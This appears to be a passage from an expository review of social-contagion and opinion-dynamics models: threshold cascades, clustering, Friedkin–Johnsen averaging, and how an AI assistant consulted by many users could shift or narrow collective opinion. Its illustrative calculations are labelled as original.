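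The result of Eckles and colleagues also covers only how fast a view spreads, while for many opinions the question is whether they spread at all. When adoption is permanent and one adopting contact can always convert someone eventually, a view that starts anywhere in a connected network reaches everyone, so only the speed can vary.

Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, address both questions with a model in which adopters influence others only for a limited time. Each exposure to an adopter has some probability of converting a person, and that probability rises once the person has met a set number of different adopters. Random ties reach more people than clustered ties but provide less reinforcement from multiple adopters. In one example, everyone has six contacts and the spread starts with one person and two of that person's contacts.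 In a random network, these three can reach 14 others in the first step, but almost nobody hears from more than one of them. In a ring, three adjacent adopters reach only six others, of whom two know all three adopters and two more know two of them.

Whether clustering or shortcuts matter more depends on how likely people are to adopt before and after reinforcement. Even under the most favourable conditions, clustered networks did better by a margin of 5% in only 22% of the combinations of probabilities Wan and colleagues examined. Their advantage shrank further when adopters stayed influential for longer or people had more contacts, until it remained only where adoption was very unlikely before reinforcement and nearly certain after it. Centola and Macy's model is the extreme case, so their mechanism is sound, but their result seems to apply to a fairly small range of behaviour.

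### What people's thresholds look like

The disagreement is partly about how many people will follow a single contact, which researchers can measure. Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, did so with 399 online participants. Each participant considered seven "products", each a lottery represented by an urn of 40 balls. Adopting a product meant drawing a ball that paid 300 points if it was blue and nothing if it was orange, while declining paid a guaranteed 100 points. For every product, participants said whether they would adopt if zero, one, two, three or four of four peers had. One of these decisions later determined their payment. A participant's threshold was the smallest number of peers at which they switched to adopting.

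This avoids a problem with field data, in which each person faces only one level of adoption among their contacts, so their response to other levels is unknown. The method does not force people to have a threshold, but 93% of the response patterns were consistent with one.

Lazzaro and colleagues varied how attractive the lottery looked (90% or 50% of the visible balls were blue) and how many balls they hid. When 90% of the balls were blue and none were hidden, participants who adopted needed 0.30 peers on average, and 83% of all participants would adopt with at most one peer. Hiding half of the balls raised the average to 1.59 and lowered the share to 36%. With 50% blue balls and none hidden, the average was 1.83. Many participants in that case still waited for others, even though peers could not reveal anything about the odds and the lottery was worth 150 points on average against a guaranteed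 100. Thresholds also differed a lot between people facing the same lottery, and those who expected better odds needed slightly fewer peers.

The researchers then assigned the measured thresholds at random to 399 simulated people on a ring, each with four contacts. They started with two adjacent adopters and gradually replaced local ties with long ones. More long ties meant more adopters for the attractive products with up to half of the balls hidden, and long ties did not reduce adoption for any product. For the unattractive products, and for the one with every ball hidden, adoption hardly spread at any level of rewiring.

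The results were similar on real networks of American school friends and of Chinese and Indian villagers. These networks already contain long ties, so even without rewiring, products with few or no hidden balls spread almost as far as they could. Rewiring 10% of ties increased spread most for the attractive product with half of its balls hidden.

Some people with low thresholds remained for every product, and these are the people long ties can convert. Lazzaro and colleagues suggest that such people may have been rarer in Centola's 2010 experiment, where a health behaviour spread better through clustered networks than through networks with long ties. They may also be rarer for contested opinions. Agreeing with a friend about a lottery carries no social risk, whereas a political or moral view can damage a person's standing, and the experiment excluded such pressure. The random assignment of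 thresholds matters too, because like-minded people often know each other. If most of the cautious people belonged to the same groups, a long tie into one of those groups would have little effect.

### Clustering and the cascade window

Clustering also changes the conditions for a global cascade in random networks. *Complex Contagions and hybrid phase transitions in unclustered and clustered random networks* (Miller, 2018) studies networks built entirely from triangles, in which all three members know each other. Suppose one member adopts, a second needs one adopting contact and the third needs two. The second member follows the first, and together they convert the third. Without the tie between the first two, the second would not adopt, and the third would have only one adopting contact. People who need two adopters can therefore help start a cascade in these networks, whereas in Watts's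 random networks only vulnerable people can. People who need two adopters also tend to have more contacts than vulnerable people, so they pass the view to more people.

McSweeney (2018), in *Single-Seed Cascades on Clustered Networks*, considers a network in which the average person belongs to three triangles and so has six contacts. The number of triangles per person follows a Poisson distribution. As in Watts's condition, a single seed can start a global cascade only if each triangle the view reaches leads on average to more than one further triangle.

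| | φ = 0.19 | φ = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters needed by people with 2 or 4 contacts | 1 | 1 |
| Adopters needed by people with 6 or 8 contacts | 2 | 2 |
| Adopters needed by people with 10 contacts | 2 | 3 |
| Further triangles entered per triangle | 1.01 | 0.74 |
| Further links opened per link, same degrees but no triangles | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(McSweeney prints 0.983 for the higher threshold, but the formula gives 0.74. Both are below 1.)

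Global cascades are possible at a threshold of 0.19 but not at 0.21. The only relevant difference is in how the 10% of people with ten contacts respond. They adopt after two of their contacts have adopted at 0.19, but need three at 0.21, so a single adopter is not enough at either threshold. A triangle can provide the two adopters needed at 0.19. A network with the same degrees but no triangles falls well short of the requirement for global cascades at both thresholds.

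Clustering does not always help a view spread. When thresholds are low, almost everyone adopts once a single contact has, so the third side of a triangle only leads to someone the view would have reached anyway. When thresholds are high, a tight group can keep a view out completely. Suppose each member of a group has ten contacts, eight of them inside the group, and a threshold of 0.25. Each needs three adopting contacts but has only two outside the group, so nobody in it can be the first to adopt. The triangles in Miller's networks never share a tie, so the networks contain no wide bridges and probably understate how much clustering helps in real communities with overlapping social circles.

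### A view that starts in every group

Narrow bridges hold back an opinion because every exposure has to come from another person. An assistant can give the same answer in every local group at once, without using the ties between them.

An assistant that persuades people in many places can spread a view much faster than contact between people alone, even without long ties. On a ring of a million people who each have four contacts and adopt a view once two of those contacts hold it, a view that starts with one pair takes half a million steps to reach everyone. If the assistant instead persuades 1% of people at random, the view can start to spread wherever two of them are within four places of each other, which happens at about 400 points around the ring. It would reach about 90% of people within 3,000 steps. The assistant could also convert someone inside the tight group that no outside view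 could enter. Any member who knew that person and two adopters outside the group would then have the three adopters they need.

Users might also count the assistant as one of their sources. Someone who needed two adopting contacts would then need only one, so a single long tie to an adopter would be enough. It is uncertain whether people do this, and it may depend on why they wanted several sources. An assistant's answer could make a claim more credible, but it seems less able to show that a view is acceptable among the user's friends. A user who learns that two friends got their opinion from the same assistant might also reasonably count them as one source.

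In one simulation, Centola and Macy gave about one person in each neighbourhood enough influence to convert all of their contacts alone, and rewiring still did not help the view to spread. To keep average influence constant, they had reduced everyone else's, so that in one case converting someone took three ordinary adopters where two had been enough. The influential people had to adopt the view before they could pass it on, whereas the assistant can give its answer everywhere from the start. But if people who rely on the assistant listen less to their friends, its view could appear in every group and still spread poorly within them.

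## A threshold model with an assistant that everyone consults

The threshold rule can treat an assistant as one more source. Unlike a contact, the assistant is linked to every user and holds its view before any user adopts it. The version below assumes that the assistant gives all users the same answer and never changes it. The rule and the figures calculated from it are an original illustration, not published findings, though most of the parts come from published models. Unless stated otherwise, the figures are for Watts's random networks with Poisson degrees, a threshold of 0.18 and permanent adoption.

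### The assistant as an extra contact

In Watts's rule, all contacts count equally. Unicomb, Iñiguez and Karsai (2017), in *Threshold driven contagion on weighted networks*, gave contacts different weights, so that a person adopts once the adopting contacts carry at least a fraction φ of the total weight. Suppose the assistant supports the new view and counts as much as w ordinary contacts. A user with k contacts, m of whom have adopted, then adopts when

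(m + w)/(k + w) ≥ φ.

With w = 1, the assistant alone is enough to make users with up to four contacts adopt, because it carries at least 1/5 of the total weight, which is above the threshold of 0.18. Users with five to ten contacts also need one adopting contact, and those with 11 to 15 need two. Without the assistant, one adopting contact is enough for users with up to five contacts, and two are enough for users with up to 11.

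Watts's cascade condition does not cover this case, because Porter and Gleeson derive it by assuming that nobody adopts without an adopting contact. Here, users all consult the same assistant, and those who adopt its view from that exposure alone form the seed. The equation for large seeds still applies, provided it includes these users. At an average degree of 10, about 3% of users adopt from the assistant alone and another 55% need one adopting contact. Nearly everyone eventually adopts, whereas only the first 3% would if users kept their conclusions to themselves.

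A small increase in the average number of contacts can stop the view from spreading widely. When users average 14 contacts, the assistant alone persuades only 0.2% of them, but nearly everyone else follows. When they average 15, it persuades about 0.1%, and hardly anyone follows. These first adopters are poorly placed to spread the view because the assistant converts the people with the fewest contacts. *Core-periphery structure induces double phase transitions in information cascades* (2026) uses the same threshold and an average of ten contacts in simulations, and likewise finds global cascades in a wider range of networks when initial adopters make up 0.5% of the population than when they make up 0.1%.

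Raising the average number of contacts by one can prevent an opinion from spreading widely, even when people need half of their sources to agree. With φ = 0.5 and w = 1, only users with at most one contact adopt the opinion from the assistant's influence alone. At an average degree of 3, these users make up 20% of all users, and nearly everyone else then adopts the opinion too. At an average degree of 4, they make up 9%, and the spread stops at about 12%.

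Uneven weights can slow or speed the spread of a view. Unicomb and colleagues simulated 10,000 people with seven contacts each and a threshold of 0.25, and made half of the links strong and half weak. Compared with equal weights, a moderate difference between strong and weak links slowed the cascade, and a large difference sped it up. For example, someone with two strong and five weak contacts would need two adopters if all seven counted equally. If a strong contact counts 1.3 and a weak one 0.7, two weak adopters supply 23% of the total weight, just below the threshold. If the weights are 1.7 and 0.3, a single strong adopter supplies 35%, which is enough. The assistant resembles a strong contact that everyone shares, but giving it more weight leaves less for users' friends.

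### A fixed share of influence

An assistant with a fixed w has less influence on users with many contacts. With w = 1, it has a quarter of the influence on someone with three contacts and 2% of the influence on someone with 49. People may not divide their attention this way. A user with many contacts could rely on the assistant just as much as a user with few.

The alternative is to give the assistant the same share s of all influence on every user. The contacts divide the remaining 1 − s equally, so a user adopts when

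s + (1 − s)m/k ≥ φ, or equivalently m/k ≥ (φ − s)/(1 − s).

This is Watts's rule with a lower threshold, so his results apply directly.

| Assistant's share (s) | Effective threshold | Most contacts a vulnerable person can have | Upper edge of the cascade window (average degree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.137 | 7 | 9.1 |
| 0.10 | 0.089 | 11 | 15.1 |
| 0.15 | 0.035 | 28 | 38 |
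| 0.18 or more | 0 or less | everyone adopts at once | – |

The effect accelerates because s lowers the threshold towards zero, and the maximum number of contacts a vulnerable person can have is the inverse of that threshold. At an average degree of 10, no single seed can start a global cascade without the assistant, but more than 99% of people could start one if the assistant's share is 0.10.

At that share, nobody adopts because of the assistant alone, since 0.10 is below the threshold of 0.18. Every adopter after the seed has at least one adopting contact, and if a survey asked people whom they had last heard the view from, they would name only friends. But the view would hardly have spread if the assistant had stayed neutral and played no part in users' decisions. In this range, common exposure to the assistant brings people closer to the threshold and person-to-person spread takes them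 past it, so it makes little sense to attribute the result to only one of the two.

Once s reaches φ, everyone who consults the assistant adopts by common exposure, and the network no longer matters. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) contains a similar condition for users who see an AI credibility label. The label alone determines the first user's judgement when they give its evidence at least as much weight as their own.

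A small share of influence has much less effect when thresholds are higher. If φ is 0.5, a share of 0.10 lowers the effective threshold to 0.44, so only people with one or two contacts are vulnerable and there is still no cascade window. The assistant would need a third of all influence to lower the effective threshold to 0.25, where a single seed could start a global cascade. With half of all influence, it would make everyone adopt without a cascade. The experiments on individuals address how much influence assistants really have, but the same measured share could be decisive for one opinion and negligible for another, depending on their thresholds.

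Treating the assistant as a change in thresholds also requires its answer to be fixed. Hurd and Gleeson (2012), in *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights*, let the strength of links vary at random and calculate who adopts at each step. Their results are exact when influences reaching a person from different parts of the network are independent. A shared source would normally break this independence, but an assistant with one unchanging answer does not, because it alters each user's threshold by a known amount before anything has spread. An assistant that learned from its users' opinions could not be treated this way and belongs with the models of lock-in.

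### An assistant that backs the prevailing view

Many answers presumably favour what most people already think. An assistant that gives such answers adds no weight in favour of adoption but still takes up a share s of the user's attention. A user then adopts when (1 − s)m/k reaches φ, so the effective threshold rises to φ/(1 − s).

| Assistant's share (s) | Effective threshold | Most contacts a vulnerable person can have | Upper edge of the cascade window (average degree) |
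|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.189 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 0.15 | 0.212 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 0.20 | 0.225 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 0.30 | 0.257 | 3 | no window |

An assistant that opposes the new view limits cascades in steps as its share grows, because people have whole numbers of contacts. At a share of 0.10, it has no effect on cascades from single seeds, whereas an assistant with the same share that supports the new view moves the upper edge of the window from 5.8 to 15.1. Just above 0.10, people with five contacts stop being vulnerable, and above 0.28 the window closes. If thresholds varied across the population, the change would be gradual.

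An opposing share also makes large seeds less effective. In a population of a million with an average degree of 8, converting almost everyone takes about 20,000 random adopters when the opposing share is 0.15, up from between 5,000 and 7,000.

An outside observer could easily miss this effect. If a new view that would have spread at an average degree of 5 stays with the few people who thought of it, the assistant's other users simply keep the opinion they had before. An assistant that repeats the consensus would also hold back a false rumour and a justified correction by the same amount.

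### When thresholds vary

So far everyone has had the same threshold. If thresholds vary, an assistant that supports the new view converts some people by itself and brings others close enough to their thresholds that a few more adopters would convert them.

*Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal, 2026) examines which distributions of thresholds allow single seeds to succeed in very dense networks. This depends mainly on how many people have thresholds close to zero. If the probability density of thresholds rises without limit towards zero, the extra links that come with more contacts outweigh each person's greater resistance, and the window has no upper edge. If the density falls to zero there, sufficiently dense networks always resist a single seed. If it approaches a finite, nonzero value, that value equals the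 average number of further links that each link opens in a very dense network, so cascades are possible when it is above 1 but not when it is below 1.

An assistant with share s lowers thresholds just above s to just above zero. If f is the density of the original thresholds, the density near zero becomes (1 − s)f(s). Suppose the original thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Without the assistant, the density at zero is about 0.01, so a very dense network is safe from cascades started by a single seed. With s = 0.10, the density at zero rises to 2.0.

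Granovetter's crowd, where everyone sees everyone, shows the steps. With those thresholds and no assistant, about 6% of the crowd would have to adopt for some other reason before the rest followed. An assistant with a share of 0.10 needs no such seed:

1. About 5.5% of people have thresholds of 0.10 or less and adopt on its word.
2. The assistant's 10% and these adopters' part of the remaining 90% together make up 15% of the influence on everyone else, which brings total adoption to 27%.
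3. The influence is now 34%, and nearly everyone adopts.

The first step alone would have fallen just short of the required 6%. It succeeds because the assistant continues to influence the people it did not convert.

### Partial use and rival assistants

Not everyone consults an assistant, and those who do may not consult the same one. Non-users keep their original threshold, so a population in which only some people use an assistant has two thresholds. Suppose a random fraction of people use an assistant that has a share of 0.10 and supports the new view. Everyone with up to five contacts is still vulnerable, and users with six to 11 contacts are now vulnerable too.

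| People who use the assistant | Upper edge of the cascade window (average degree) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8 |
| 10% | 7.4 |
| 25% | 10.9 |
| 50% | 13.2 |
| Everyone | 15.1 |

If a quarter of the population uses the assistant, that is enough to produce more than half of the full effect. The effect also depends on which people use it. Users with five contacts or fewer were vulnerable anyway, so their use adds nothing at this share. If users are mostly friends with each other, conditions among them resemble full use, while the rest of the network stays much as it was. A view might then spread through the users but not beyond them.

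Rival assistants cancel out less often than one might expect. Let a user consult two, one with share s₁ that supports the new view and one with share s₂ that opposes it. The user adopts when

m/k ≥ (φ − s₁)/(1 − s₁ − s₂).

If both shares are 0.10 and φ is 0.18, the effective threshold falls to 0.10. The two assistants count as a pair of contacts of whom one has adopted, which is 50% support when the person needs only 18%. In general, a set of assistants lowers the threshold whenever the new view has more than a fraction φ of their combined influence. At φ = 0.18, the opposing assistant needs about 4.6 times its rival's influence to restore the original threshold. At φ = 0.5, two equally influential rivals cancel out.

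This follows from an asymmetry in the threshold model, in which people adopt the new view at a low threshold and never return to the old one. Competitive threshold models remove part of that asymmetry by letting two views spread at once. In *Influence Blocking Maximization in Social Networks under the Competitive Linear Threshold Model* (2011), each link has one weight for the positive view and one for the negative, and each person draws a separate random threshold for each view. *Learnability of Competitive Threshold Models* (2022) extends this to any number of views.

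A person in these models can reach more than one threshold in the same step, so the modeller needs a rule for which view the person adopts. In the 2011 model it is the negative view, in an earlier version it is picked at random, and in the 2022 model it is whichever view is numbered first. Such ties may be rare among friends with different opinions, but two assistants that reach all their users at once could produce many. The result would then depend on a tie-breaking rule that has little to do with how people resolve conflicting advice.

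### Steady persuasion and people who never adopt

An assistant might also persuade a few users outright from time to time, while the rest give it no weight. Ruan, Iñiguez and colleagues studied this kind of outside influence in *Kinetics of social contagion* (2015), with mass media and advertising in mind. In their model, people adopt spontaneously at a constant rate p, or as soon as a fraction φ of their contacts have adopted. A random share r of people are immune and never adopt. They still count as contacts, so they make adoption harder for those around them.

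Any steady rate of spontaneous adoption above zero eventually converts everyone who is not immune, whatever the threshold and the average degree. Outside the cascade window, spontaneous adopters accumulate until they form a large seed, and local cascades then grow and merge. The window therefore affects only how quickly the view spreads.

Immune people can make adoption very slow. Ruan and colleagues simulated 10,000 people with an average degree of 7, a threshold of 0.2 and a spontaneous adoption rate of p = 0.0005 per time step. At that rate, spontaneous adoption alone would take about 1,400 steps to convert half of those who can adopt. When few people were immune, adoption started slowly and then accelerated sharply. When about 70% were immune, the acceleration disappeared and adoption depended mostly on spontaneous converts. This happened because too many contacts of the people who could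 adopt were immune and would never help them reach their thresholds. The people who could adopt still formed a large connected group until about 86% were immune. *Local cascades induced global contagion*, which applied the model with varied thresholds to Skype data, puts the change from fast to slow adoption at about 80%.

The finding that any steady rate of persuasion is enough depends on adoption being permanent. If people also gave up the view at some rate, weak persuasion might sustain only a small minority of adopters. The assumption of an immune share may also fit opinions less well than products, because people who refuse a product for good may be more common than people whose opinion neither evidence nor peers could change.

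Ruan and colleagues show that, for a single seed, making a fraction r of people immune multiplies the left side of Watts's cascade condition by 1 − r. At a threshold of 0.18, the cascade window closes once about 49% of people are immune. If an assistant with a share of 0.10 supports the new view, that figure rises to about 83%, provided that the immune people are scattered at random. A typical-sized minority of people who can't be persuaded would therefore do little to protect everyone else.

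### People who follow the trend

*Trend-driven information cascades on random networks* considers people who ignore their contacts and adopt a view only once it is common enough in the whole population. They might learn how common it is from polls or the news. At first they behave like immune people, so the cascade condition contains the same factor, with the share μ of trend followers in place of r. If the cascade reaches their threshold, they all adopt together and help convert the others.

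When 40% of people are trend followers and both kinds of threshold are 0.18, cascades become possible at an average degree of about 1.9, compared with 1.0 when nobody follows trends. Between 1.9 and 2.3, cascades remain small and include only people who respond to their contacts. At 2.3, they reach the trend followers and jump in size. Cascades no longer start when about half the population follows trends. In sparse networks, a moderate share of trend followers produced the largest cascades on average, partly because trend followers can adopt even when they have no connection to the main group.

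An assistant that reports what most people think could turn its users into partial trend followers. It opposes a new view until a majority holds it, then supports it. If the assistant's share is 0.15, users' effective threshold would be 0.21 before the switch and 0.035 after it. At an average degree of 5, the initial opposition closes the cascade window, and a single seed never spreads far enough to cause the switch. At an average degree of 3, the window stays open, and a successful cascade passes the halfway mark, after which there is almost no resistance. Such an assistant would make changes of opinion rarer but more complete.

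*Cascading behavior of an extended Watts model on networks* lowers the threshold of people in direct contact with the seed. This would suit a seed of users who quote the assistant, since they may carry more authority than users who give a personal opinion. The paper tested the model on a Facebook network of about 4,000 people, with 43 contacts on average and a seed of 1%. In most cases, cascades occurred over a wider range of thresholds than in a randomised network with the same degrees, which the paper attributes to clustering. But the paper's equations imply that the effect of the lower thresholds vanishes as the seed shrinks, because hardly anyone then has a contact in it. An assistant that everyone consults lowers thresholds throughout the network, so it can widen the cascade window even for a seed of one person.

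### When no cascade can start

The cascade condition concerns average behaviour in very large networks. Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, give an exact test for a network of any size. They study institutions whose members may come under pressure to harm others. Rules, incentives and hierarchy put a standing pressure on each member, and colleagues who already take part in the harm add peer pressure of varying strength. Subtracting the standing pressure from a member's threshold gives the net threshold, which is the peer pressure still needed for that member to take part.

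Assuming that standing pressure alone is not enough to make anyone act, no group of up to n seeds can convert anybody else if and only if every member's n strongest incoming influences add up to less than that member's net threshold. If every member meets this condition, the seeds convert nobody in the first step, so the second step starts from the same situation and nothing changes later. If some member does not meet it, that member's n most influential colleagues are a group of seeds that can convert them.

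Standing pressure is the closest published counterpart to an assistant's share of influence. The main difference is that thresholds in this model are fixed amounts, so standing pressure does not reduce the influence of peers. Suppose each of a person's k contacts supplies 1/k of influence and the threshold is 0.18. With a standing pressure of 0.10, people with up to 12 contacts are vulnerable. If the assistant's 0.10 is instead taken from the contacts' share, the limit is 11.

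If there is no assistant in the illustration, the test requires everyone to have at least 12 contacts for the population to withstand any two seeds. This minimum rises to 23 if an assistant supports the new view with a share of 0.10, and falls to 10 if it opposes the view with a share of 0.15. The test is strict because it counts even one more conversion as a cascade. Any population of millions will include somebody with only a few contacts and will fail the test. It is better suited to a committee or a small firm, where one can list who influences whom and a single extra convert may change a decision.

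Harris and Topaz also allow some peers to have a protective effect, for example because their misconduct alarms colleagues and makes them more careful. These peers offer no protection in the worst case, because the most dangerous choice of seeds excludes them. But an assistant that always opposes the new view influences users whoever the seeds are, so it raises every user's net threshold even in the worst case.

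## Averaging models: gradual drift instead of a tipping point

In a threshold model, an influence below a person's threshold does not change their opinion. Averaging models, the main alternative, treat an opinion as a number, here from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favour). People move part of the way towards the opinions they encounter, so even a weak influence has a small effect.

### Consensus and stubbornness

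The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the simplest version in 1974. Person i gives weight W_ij to the opinion of person j, and the weights add up to 1. In each round, everyone adopts the weighted average:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j W_ij x_j(t).

If influence can travel from anyone to anyone else, everyone ends up with the same opinion, however far apart they started. The only exceptions are networks in which opinions keep cycling. For example, two people who each copy the other completely would swap opinions forever.

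The shared opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions. If people weigh their contacts equally and every link runs both ways, a person's weight in that average is proportional to their number of contacts, so someone with ten contacts counts five times as much as someone with two.

In 1990, Friedkin and Johnsen accounted for lasting disagreement by adding stubbornness (λ), the weight that people keep on their own initial opinion:

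x_i(t+1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j W_ij x_j(t).

Suppose half of a population starts with an opinion of 0.2 and half with 0.6, and everyone's stubbornness is 0.3. If people listen equally to both camps, the gap between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.12 and stays there. If 90% of the weight people give to others goes to their own camp, the gap shrinks only to 0.27. The average opinion is 0.4 throughout.

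### An AI that edits what people say

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, by Tsirtsis and colleagues, adds an AI system to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The AI edits posts before other people read them, as a button that offers to improve a draft might. A person with opinion x_j then appears to hold the opinion

y_j = m x_j + (1 − m) ν,

and contacts average the y values instead of the x values. The AI leaves a post unchanged only if it expresses the opinion ν, its neutral point. It pulls all other posts towards ν, with a strength of 1 − m.

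With λ = 0.3, m = 0.8, ν = 0.8 and an initial average opinion of 0.4, editing everyone's posts once raises the average opinion they express by 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.08. Readers give 70% of their weight to others, so their own average rises by 0.056. In the next round, people write from these higher opinions and the AI edits their posts again. Each increase is 56% of the one before (0.7 × 0.8), so the total increase approaches 0.056/(1 − 0.56), or about 0.13. The average opinion therefore moves from 0.4 to about 0.53, from slightly against to slightly in favour.

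In general, the lasting shift is the one-off push multiplied by

(1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)),

which is about 1.6 here. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove this for populations in which everyone is equally stubborn and everyone's total influence on others is the same. The second condition holds, for example, if linked people always give each other equal weight. The network amplifies the push only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which is impossible once people give their initial opinion at least half of the weight.

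The table keeps the initial average at 0.4 and ν at 0.8.

| Strength of the AI (1 − m) | One-off push | Lasting shift, λ = 0.1 | Lasting shift, λ = 0.3 | Lasting shift, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

A stronger AI always shifts opinion further, but the effect doesn't jump at any particular strength. The network multiplies weak pushes more than strong ones.

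The shift does not produce unanimity. With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, the two camps end up as follows.

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| People listen equally to both camps | 0.34 and 0.46 | 0.47 and 0.59 |
| 90% of the weight on others goes to their own camp | 0.26 and 0.54 | 0.42 and 0.64 |

When the camps mix evenly, the AI moves both by the same amount and the gap between them stays at 0.12. When people listen mostly to their own camp, the AI also narrows the gap, from 0.27 to 0.22, because it weakens the support that members of each camp give one another.

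The same equations describe an assistant that users consult directly. The assistant has the same effect as an extra contact who always holds the opinion ν and receives a fraction 1 − m of the weight people give to others. Its share of all influence is then s = (1 − λ)(1 − m), and the lasting shift simplifies to s/(s + λ) of the distance between the initial average and ν. In the threshold model with φ = 0.18, an assistant with the example's share of s = 0.14 would make everyone with up to 21 contacts vulnerable, instead of up to five, and could allow one person to tip a whole network. In the averaging model, it shifts the average by 0.13 regardless of how many contacts people have.

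If nobody is stubborn, however, any assistant with a fixed opinion eventually brings everyone to that opinion. With a share of 0.05, the remaining distance halves about every 14 rounds. Averaging models can therefore predict unanimity too, but users approach it slowly, and even a little stubbornness prevents it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the model on a network of about 80,000 Twitter users with 1.7 million follower links. They estimated the AI's effect from edits that Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's open models, had made to real posts, instead of assuming a straight-line formula. The AI edited the posts of only some users, chosen at random. In runs on abortion with an average stubbornness of 0.3 and 40% of users initially in favour, the average opinion stayed against without the AI and became more favourable as more people used it. The shift was largest when the population was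 almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side.

Across the settings tested, the lasting shift was at most 8.9 times the average one-off push, when 60% of users had their posts edited. If the push is small, the shift can still be modest at that ratio. The formula can give a factor of 8.9 only if stubbornness is about 0.1 or less. The Twitter network does not meet the formula's conditions, but the shift also grew in the simulations as users became less stubborn. The simulated users accepted every edit, which real users might not do.

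The Friedkin–Johnsen model has better support. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite tests of it in human experiments and real-world data, including studies of book clubs and the negotiations for the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Those tests make it plausible that people average opinions, but they don't show how much weight people give an AI.

### Predictions that follow each user

An AI can also bring people together without having an opinion of its own. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, model a platform that predicts each user's opinion and recommends content to match. Each period has three steps:

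1. The user's starting opinion becomes a mixture of their innate opinion and the platform's prediction, which receives weight β.
2. Users average with their contacts under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, but their stubbornness now ties them to this starting opinion.
3. The platform records the resulting opinions and retrains on them.

In the simplest version, the platform predicts that each user will hold the same opinion as last time. It gives different users different content and favours no side, yet opinions move closer together. This happens because stubborn people return to a starting opinion that already reflects their contacts' influence from the previous period, instead of returning to their innate opinion as they do in the ordinary model.

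For the two camps that mostly listen to themselves, the final gap between them is 0.27 if people ignore the platform (β = 0), 0.21 if β is 0.5, 0.07 if it is 0.9 and less than 0.01 if it is 0.99. These figures assume that opinions settle before each retraining. The average opinion stays at 0.4, but an AI with a fixed neutral point would move it.

Wu and colleagues prove that the average opinion stays the same and the variance of opinions falls as β rises, provided that everyone has the same number of contacts, the same stubbornness and the same β. Full consensus requires less uniformity. If links run both ways in a connected network and everyone gives some weight to their contacts and some to their starting opinion, people would keep disagreeing without the platform but reach consensus as β approaches 1.

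The last condition is hard to meet, because at β = 1 a person's innate opinion has no direct influence after the first period. A platform is unlikely to replace people's convictions so thoroughly, though it might come close on matters they care little about. Partial narrowing at moderate values of β seems more realistic.

The platform can also connect people who never talk. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a shopper who views five products and buys a laptop. A stranger who views the same five products the next day may see that laptop recommended. In the model, the platform has access to only some users' opinions and predicts that everyone else holds the average of those opinions. As β approaches 1, even people who completely ignore their contacts join the consensus, because the predictions they see are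 based on other people's opinions.

The simulations used real data for the starting opinions. One network consisted of 1,789 Yelp users who had reviewed the same restaurant, and another of 2,163 members of the social network Pokec whose profiles mentioned their attitude to smoking. With β set to 1, repeated retraining almost eliminated disagreement, both with perfect prediction and with three ordinary prediction methods given only 80% of the opinions. But the model generated all later changes of opinion, so the simulations test the mathematics under messier conditions, not whether people behave this way.

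Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, reach a different result for personal assistants. In their model, each assistant keeps a running average of its user's values and pulls the user towards it. The user's contacts and circumstances also pull on the user, and circumstances favour different values in different groups. If circumstances stay the same, the average eventually matches the user's values. The assistant's pull then disappears, and the population settles on the same values it would have reached without assistants.

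The two models differ in what an assistant displaces. In the model of Wu and colleagues, the more weight people give the platform, the less they give their innate opinions, which are the source of their differences. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, the assistant does not reduce the influence of people's circumstances. Whether an assistant that repeats users' views back to them makes them more alike would therefore depend on whether their differences come from old convictions or from conditions they still experience. Tomašev and colleagues find a lasting pull towards uniformity if the developer gives all assistants the same values, even when people have little influence on one another.

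### An assistant that learns from everyone

A population that agrees may still be wrong. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this with people trying to learn a fact, such as the size of a risk. Each person starts with one noisy but unbiased piece of information. The best possible estimate is the simple average of all these pieces.

People then average under DeGroot's rule, with an AI as an additional source. If p_i is person i's belief and a is the AI's answer, then

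p_i(t+1) = (1 − β_i) Σ_j T_ij p_j(t) + β_i a(t),

a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) Σ_i α_i p_i(t).

T_ij is the weight that person i gives person j, and β_i is how much person i relies on the AI. The training weight α_i is how much person i's belief counts in the AI's data. The AI keeps a fraction ρ of its previous answer at each update, so a low ρ means fast retraining. Beliefs reach a consensus with or without the AI, and the AI affects only how close that consensus is to the best estimate.

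Suppose a majority outnumbers a minority by two to one, and two people in the same group are five times as likely to be in contact as two people in different groups. The majority has 67% of the information, but without an AI its information gets 76% of the weight in the consensus because its members have more contacts. With an AI whose training weights match the group sizes, the paper's formula gives the majority's information the following weights.

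| Reliance on the AI | Fast retraining (ρ = 0.1) | Slow retraining (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in both groups | 72% | 69% |
| 1% in the majority, 90% in the minority | 81% | 74% |
| 90% in the majority, 1% in the minority | 61% | 65% |

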